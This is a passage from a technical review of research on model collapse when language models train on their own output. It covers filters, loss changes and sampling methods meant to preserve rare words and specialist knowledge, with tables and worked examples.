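*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, from June 2026, shows that such a filter can cause collapse even when old data are kept. Its proof assumes that the data follow a bell curve and that the filter always favours points near one target. The original data stay in the training set, but their share shrinks as selected points accumulate around the target. The variance of the training set approaches zero following a power law, falling quickly at first and more slowly later.

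In the paper's main experiments, the researchers divided real images among ten parties so that each held an uneven sample of the classes. In each round, a model generated four times as many images as needed, and a filter kept a quarter of them by comparing them with the parties' images. The table shows recall after ten rounds. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generated images cover. CIFAR-10 contains varied objects and animals, and CelebA contains faces.

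| Selection method | Recall, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Closest to cluster centres | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Closest to the average real image | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Matching variation in real images | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Reference combined across parties | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Scores combined across parties | 0.58 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, all three standard methods preserved less variety than random selection. On faces they did better, probably because even an uneven set of faces contains the features that most faces share. The methods also reduced collapse when each party had a balanced sample of the classes. Their poor result on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the narrow reference data, not from selection itself.

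The methods in the last two rows use summaries of all ten parties' data without sharing the real images. Hospitals could use a similar arrangement to include rare diseases that no single hospital sees often. However, these results come from images, and a combined reference would still miss a disease that none of the hospitals recorded.

### Finding correct answers to hard problems

Even a perfect check cannot keep a correct answer that the model never writes. Ding, Xi and colleagues studied this problem in mathematics in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024). They had models write eight solutions to each problem, kept those whose final answer was correct, and trained the models on them for several rounds. The models produced many correct solutions to easy problems but few or none to hard ones. The training data became easier and more predictable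 than the original human solutions, a change the team calls tail narrowing. Performance improved when they added a human solution for each unsolved problem to the training data.

They then compared two ways of finding more solutions to the hard problems. One drew up to 128 samples per problem. The other gave the model part of a human solution after it failed, and added further steps if it failed again. The table shows the share of training problems each method solved, and the trained model's average accuracy on test questions from the same three datasets.

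| Model | Solved, 8 samples (%) | Solved, up to 128 (%) | Solved, guided (%) | Accuracy, 8 samples (%) | Accuracy, up to 128 (%) | Accuracy, guided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 80.7 | 82.0 | 21.5 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.6 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 79.8 | 92.2 | 93.6 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 31.2 |

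Guidance gave better accuracy with far fewer samples. For Llama3-8B, it needed 320,000 in total, while the method that drew up to 128 samples per problem needed 1.26 million.

Solving more training problems did not always make the trained model better. Models given a complete human solution as a hint solved over 99% of the problems, but after training they were less accurate than models given partial solutions. Models that saw the complete solution more often skipped steps in their own, which made some of the additional examples less useful for training.

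The arithmetic for rare terms is similar. If a model correctly names sarcoidosis in 2% of samples, increasing the number of samples from 8 to 128 raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 15% to 92%. If it names the disease in only 0.01% of samples, 128 samples give a chance of about 1.3%. Adding a textbook description of the disease to the prompt could make each sample more likely to name it, so far fewer samples would be needed. Like the partial solutions, the description adds human knowledge. Ding, Xi and colleagues did not count rare words, and a correct solution to a hard problem may contain only common ones.

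### When ranking helps

No experiment described here measures whether a fact-checking judge preserves rare words over several generations. Le did not test reward models or factual checks, and most of the evidence on outside rankers is about accuracy or images. A developer can still test the main conditions before training.

Ranking can protect specialist content only if at least one candidate contains it. To check this, the developer can take a list of questions with known specialist answers and count how often at least one candidate gives the correct term. If this is rare, more samples or more informative prompts will help more than a better judge.

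The judge must also choose correct specialist answers more often than chance. To test this, the developer can give it sets of 16 answers in which exactly one names the correct specialist term. Random choice would pick that answer about 6% of the time. If the judge picks it less often, ranking will remove the term faster than ordinary sampling would, even if the judge improves accuracy on common questions. The test should also include sets in which a rare term is wrong, because otherwise a judge that always chose the most unusual word would pass.

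When a question has several correct answers, keeping every answer that passes a factual check protects rare ones better than keeping only the highest-ranked answer. Suppose a model asked for a cause of a long-lasting cough answers infection 60% of the time, asthma 18%, sarcoidosis 2%, and something wrong 20%. A perfect check removes only the wrong answers, so the correct ones keep their relative shares and sarcoidosis rises to 2.5%. If the developer instead keeps one answer per question and the judge always ranks infection first, sarcoidosis can enter the next training set only when none of the candidates is infection. With 16 candidates, that happens less than once in a million questions.

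## Whether training should favour text the model finds surprising

If training on a model's most likely text removes rare words, a developer could instead favour text that the model gives low probability. But that text includes mistakes as well as rare knowledge.

Le tested a filter that favours rare words on the same word-trigram models as the likelihood filters described earlier. After 12 generations on *On the Origin of Species*, rare-word coverage was 0.56 with the filter, compared with 0.20 when Le kept a random half. But perplexity on human text grew 12.3-fold with the filter, compared with 7.7-fold for the random half. On *Moby-Dick*, coverage was 0.44 compared with 0.18, and perplexity grew 7.3-fold compared with 4.2-fold. Le's explanation is that the filter "keeps rare words by keeping the errors around them". A trigram model can write only words from its corpus, so these errors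 are real words in the wrong places. A neural network that builds words from smaller pieces can also invent words, and the filter might favour those too, but Le did not test this.

The value of surprising text depends largely on where it comes from. Suppose a model generates 1,000 answers, of which 900 are ordinary and correct, 20 correctly name an uncommon disease, and 80 contain a mistake. If the ordinary answers are all more probable than the rest, keeping only the 100 least probable answers raises the share that correctly name the disease from 2% to 20%, but it also raises the share with mistakes from 8% to 80%. In a collection of medical textbooks, most of the surprising passages would be correct, so the same filter would do much less harm.

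### Penalising common words

An early attempt to move probability away from common words used human text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added to the usual training loss a penalty for giving probability to certain wrong tokens:

penalty = −Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over the tokens c that have already appeared in the passage, except the correct next token. The penalty is 0.69 for a wrong token with probability 0.5 and only 0.01 for one with probability 0.01. Common words receive most of the penalty because they appear in almost every passage. In a second stage, the model wrote its own continuations, and training penalised the phrases it repeated.

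Welleck and colleagues trained a model on 100 million words of Wikipedia and had it continue test articles by beam search. The continuations contained 9,500 distinct tokens after ordinary training and 19,100 after training with both penalties, close to the 19,800 in the human text. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Changing the training can therefore offset much of the narrowing that beam search causes.

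In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to words that a chatbot used more often than people did. The table divides the vocabulary into four groups by how often people use the words, and shows each group's share of the text in per cent.

| Words | Human | Ordinary training, greedy | Strongest penalty, greedy | Ordinary training, sampling at T = 1 |
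|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 40.0 | 49.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| Medium | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.9 | 30.2 |
| Rare | 20.0 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 20.1 |
| Rarest | 10.0 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 10.1 |

The strongest penalty reduced the share of frequent words to the human level, but medium-frequency words replaced most of them, and the rarest group hardly gained. A milder penalty reduced the rarest group to 5.8%. Penalising common words does not determine which words replace them. The strongest penalty also raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4 and lowered a score for word overlap with human replies from 0.199 to 0.174. Unrestricted sampling from the ordinary model matched human word frequencies better, but its overlap score was 0.141.

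In both papers, the models learned which words were correct from human text, and training used their own text only to find words and phrases to penalise. Neither paper tested a self-training loop.

### Ignoring tokens the model already expects

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, changed the training loss for models that learn from a mixture of human and generated text. They noticed that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to the tokens of its own text than to those of text it has not seen. Their method, Truncated Cross-Entropy (TCE), ignores any token whose probability p is above a threshold γ:

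TCE(p) = −log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ

The main experiments used γ = 0.9. The table applies this to the sentence "She was diagnosed with sarcoidosis of the lungs", with invented probabilities and each word treated as one token.

| Token | Model's probability | Ordinary loss | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| diagnosed | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| with | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| sarcoidosis | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
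| of | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0 |
| lungs | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Only "with" and "the" stop contributing to the loss. They made up about 1% of it for this sentence, but ordinary training would keep pushing their probabilities towards 1, and a corpus contains many such tokens. In the earlier greedy decoding example, the common term starts at 0.6 and the rare one at 0.4. Ordinary training pushes the common term towards 1, while TCE stops pushing at 0.9, which leaves the rare term about 0.1. Sampling could then still produce the rare term, though greedy decoding would not.

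TCE does not separate rare knowledge from mistakes. If the model wrote "sarcoma" instead of "sarcoidosis", also with probability 0.02, training would give the mistake the same weight. In one of the paper's examples, repeated rewriting of a passage about a basketball player's gambling introduced a $50,000 league fine that never happened. Names and amounts are often hard to predict, so TCE would tend to keep training on them.

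The threshold also needs care. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues illustrate this with data that follow a bell curve. Suppose biased sampling multiplies the variance by λ in each round, and training ignores every sample within *a* standard deviations of the mean. Each round then multiplies the variance by λη(a), where

η(a) = 1 + a φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *a*. If λ = 0.9, ignoring the 10% of samples nearest the mean keeps the variance almost constant. Ignoring the nearest 20% makes the variance grow by about 12% per round without limit.

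The team tested TCE on LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, two models with about 1 billion parameters each. Over six stages, the current model rewrote all the earlier text and the team added the same amount of new human text each time, so the human share fell from 100% to about 17%. They then tested the models on facts from the training text, where guessing would score 50%. In one question, the model had to give a higher probability to the statement that an album was a band's second collaboration with its producer than to the statement that it was the first.

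The paper counts a model as having failed when it scores below 75% on facts from the oldest text. It reports in one place that TCE made models last 2.3 times as long, and in another 1.7 times. The times to failure in the table are estimates, interpolated between the scores the paper reports at each stage. The mixed data combine Wikipedia text, everyday scenarios and school maths problems.

| Model | Data | Rewrites before failure, ordinary loss | Rewrites before failure, TCE |
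|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Wikipedia | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA | Mixed | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma | Wikipedia | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma | Mixed | 1.9 | 3.3 |

The benefit therefore ranged from none to more than tripling the time to failure. By the last stage, TCE models scored 1.8 to 3.9 percentage points higher on the oldest facts in all four comparisons. Focal loss, an older method that reduces a token's weight gradually as its probability rises, often did as well or better, so a sharp cut-off is not essential. With LLaMA on the mixed data, focal loss delayed failure to about 2.0 rewrites.

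### Choosing surprising documents

*Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) selects whole documents instead of tokens. The approach became known as surplexity filtering, although the 2026 version of the paper simply ranks documents by their perplexity under the current model. Llama2-7B, for example, gave a Wikipedia text on the US Bill of Rights a perplexity of 1.6 and a scientific abstract about a language database 44.5, so the filter would rank the abstract higher.

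The team started with 15,000 human-written documents. In each of ten steps, the current model continued 1,000 human-written openings, and the team added the results to the pool. They then recalculated every document's perplexity and trained the model on the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity. They tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

With this filter, Llama2-7B's text stayed about as varied as when the model trained on random human documents, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, was slightly higher. The model also put almost all its probability on a single next token less often than under any other selection rule. The results were similar for the other models.

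Nearly all the documents the filter selected were human-written, even though generated ones made up about 40% of the pool by the end. The filter therefore worked largely as a detector of machine-written text, without labels. This supports the view that keeping human data prevents much of the damage, but it is weaker evidence that surprising generated text is good training data.

In a single-round experiment, Gambetta and colleagues sorted 10,000 generated documents by perplexity and trained a separate copy of Llama2-7B on each tenth. Copies trained on more surprising documents made less concentrated predictions, though generated documents did more harm than human ones. But less predictable text would probably have this effect even if its content were wrong.

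The paper suggests an upper limit on perplexity to exclude random text, though its experiments did not need one. It describes the most surprising generated documents at the last step as informative and well formed. One describes a three-part television series about an inventor, but the paper does not report checking whether such details are true.

Document perplexity is also poor at detecting a single rare term. If a passage of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 10, replacing one typical token with a specialist term of probability 0.0001 raises the perplexity only to about 10.7. A wrong word with the same probability raises it by the same amount. The filter therefore responds mostly to the style or subject of the whole document.

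### Measuring repetition in the text alone

A filter can also look for variety without using a model. *No Model Required* estimates a document's entropy from repeated strings of words:

H = n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ)

Here n is the number of words, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest string starting at word i that does not appear earlier in the document. If a document has eight words, all different, every Λ is 1 and H is 3 bits per word. In "lung disease causes cough lung disease causes fever", the values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so H falls to 24/14, or about 1.7 bits.

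The paper compares this filter with one that uses the model's own uncertainty. In each of six generations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 80 documents at T = 1, and 40 of them became the training data for the next model. Each model started from its predecessor's weights, and no human documents entered the loop. The table shows the final text under each filter. The last three columns give the change from random selection.

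| Documents kept | Entropy (bits per word) | Distinct three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| Highest model uncertainty | 1.16 | +7% | +4% | −3% |
| Highest text entropy | 1.43 | +42% | +30% | −19% |

In the last three columns, only the text-entropy filter produced statistically significant changes. It also preserved more variety in a 3-billion-parameter model. Simpler text measures worked less well. Keeping the documents that shrank least under a standard compression program increased vocabulary by 17%, while keeping those with the fewest repeated four-word sequences had no clear benefit.

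The model's uncertainty was a poor guide because it initially depended mostly on how familiar the topic was. After one round of training, the documents' scores were also so similar that the filter chose almost at random. *No Model Required* did not run surplexity filtering itself over the six generations, but found that the spread of surplexity scores also shrank by a factor of 9 to 11 after one round. This is compatible with Gambetta and colleagues' results because their pool always contained human documents, which perplexity could separate from generated ones. In a pool of only generated text, there are far fewer differences for perplexity to detect.

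Text entropy cannot detect errors either, since a list of unrelated words would score highly. But in this experiment, the extra variety did not make the text less coherent. GPT-4o-mini, which was not told which filter had produced each document, rated the text-entropy documents 2.35 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 2.20 under random selection. These ratings did not specifically measure factual accuracy.

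Removing errors by keeping only conventional sentences may not help. *No Model Required* cites an earlier experiment in which a filter for grammatical acceptability made text lose variety faster, probably because it also discarded unusual but valid sentences.

### Asking for a different answer

A developer can also ask a model for unusual answers instead of searching its output for improbable ones. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) used this method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* to improve "coverage", by which they mean success over many tries (the pass@k measure described earlier), not coverage of rare words.

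Researchers had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write five solutions to a programming problem, each time showing it its earlier solutions and asking for a different one. They then removed the earlier solutions from the prompts and trained the model to give each of the five in response to the problem alone. A solution can be unlikely given only the problem but likely once the model has seen its other answers. The training makes such solutions more common when the model sees only the problem.

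The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved before and after training. The control used five independently written solutions per problem, as in ordinary self-training.

| Test | One try | 100 tries | Change at 100 tries, control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7 → 73.5 | 85.1 → 96.0 | +0.7 |
| MBPP+ | 66.5 → 64.8 | 74.9 → 87.4 | +1.8 |
| DS-1000 | 35.7 → 29.3 | 50.7 → 63.2 | −3.4 |

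The trained model solved 244 of the 600 problems that the original model had failed to solve in 200 attempts each. Raising the original model's temperature to 2.6 achieved part of the gain on HumanEval+, with 91.0% of problems solved in 100 tries. The method helped most with models whose solutions were very similar at the start, and did not help models whose solutions were already varied.

Fithian and colleagues trained on every solution, including incorrect ones. Asking for more solutions also produced more errors. In chains of 20, 79% of the first solutions were correct, compared with 62% of the last. This matters less in programming, where a test can pick out a program that works, than when a patient asks about a cough and has no such test.

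The approach could still suit specialist terms. If a model has already suggested infection and asthma as causes of a patient's symptoms, asking for another cause might lead it to name sarcoidosis, and researchers could then check the answer against a medical source. Fithian and colleagues tested only programming and one round of training, so they do not know whether the benefit would last under repeated self-training.

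### Variety and specialist knowledge

None of these experiments tested rare or specialist facts separately. The table shows what each method's main tests covered.

| Method | Variety | Knowledge or skill |
|---|---|---|
| Le's rare-word filter | Rare words in the corpus | None |
| Unlikelihood training | Distinct words, word frequencies, repetition | None |
| TCE | Drift in token frequencies | Facts from the training text, grammar, common sense, maths |
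| Surplexity filter | Word variety, concentration of predictions | Common sense |
| Text-entropy filter | Vocabulary, distinct phrases, repetition | Academic subjects, common sense, maths |
| Asking for different answers | Structure of programs | Programming |

The TCE test comes closest to measuring knowledge retention, but it does not separate rare facts from common ones. *No Model Required* tested academic knowledge with MMLU, which includes specialist fields such as medicine and law. After six generations, the models scored about 67.6% under all three filters, not significantly lower than at the start, even though randomly selected training documents had led to highly repetitive text. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore write with much less variety without a clear loss of academic knowledge. However, the test used only 1,000 questions, too few to rule out a fall of one or two points,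 and the paper did not report results for specialist terms separately.
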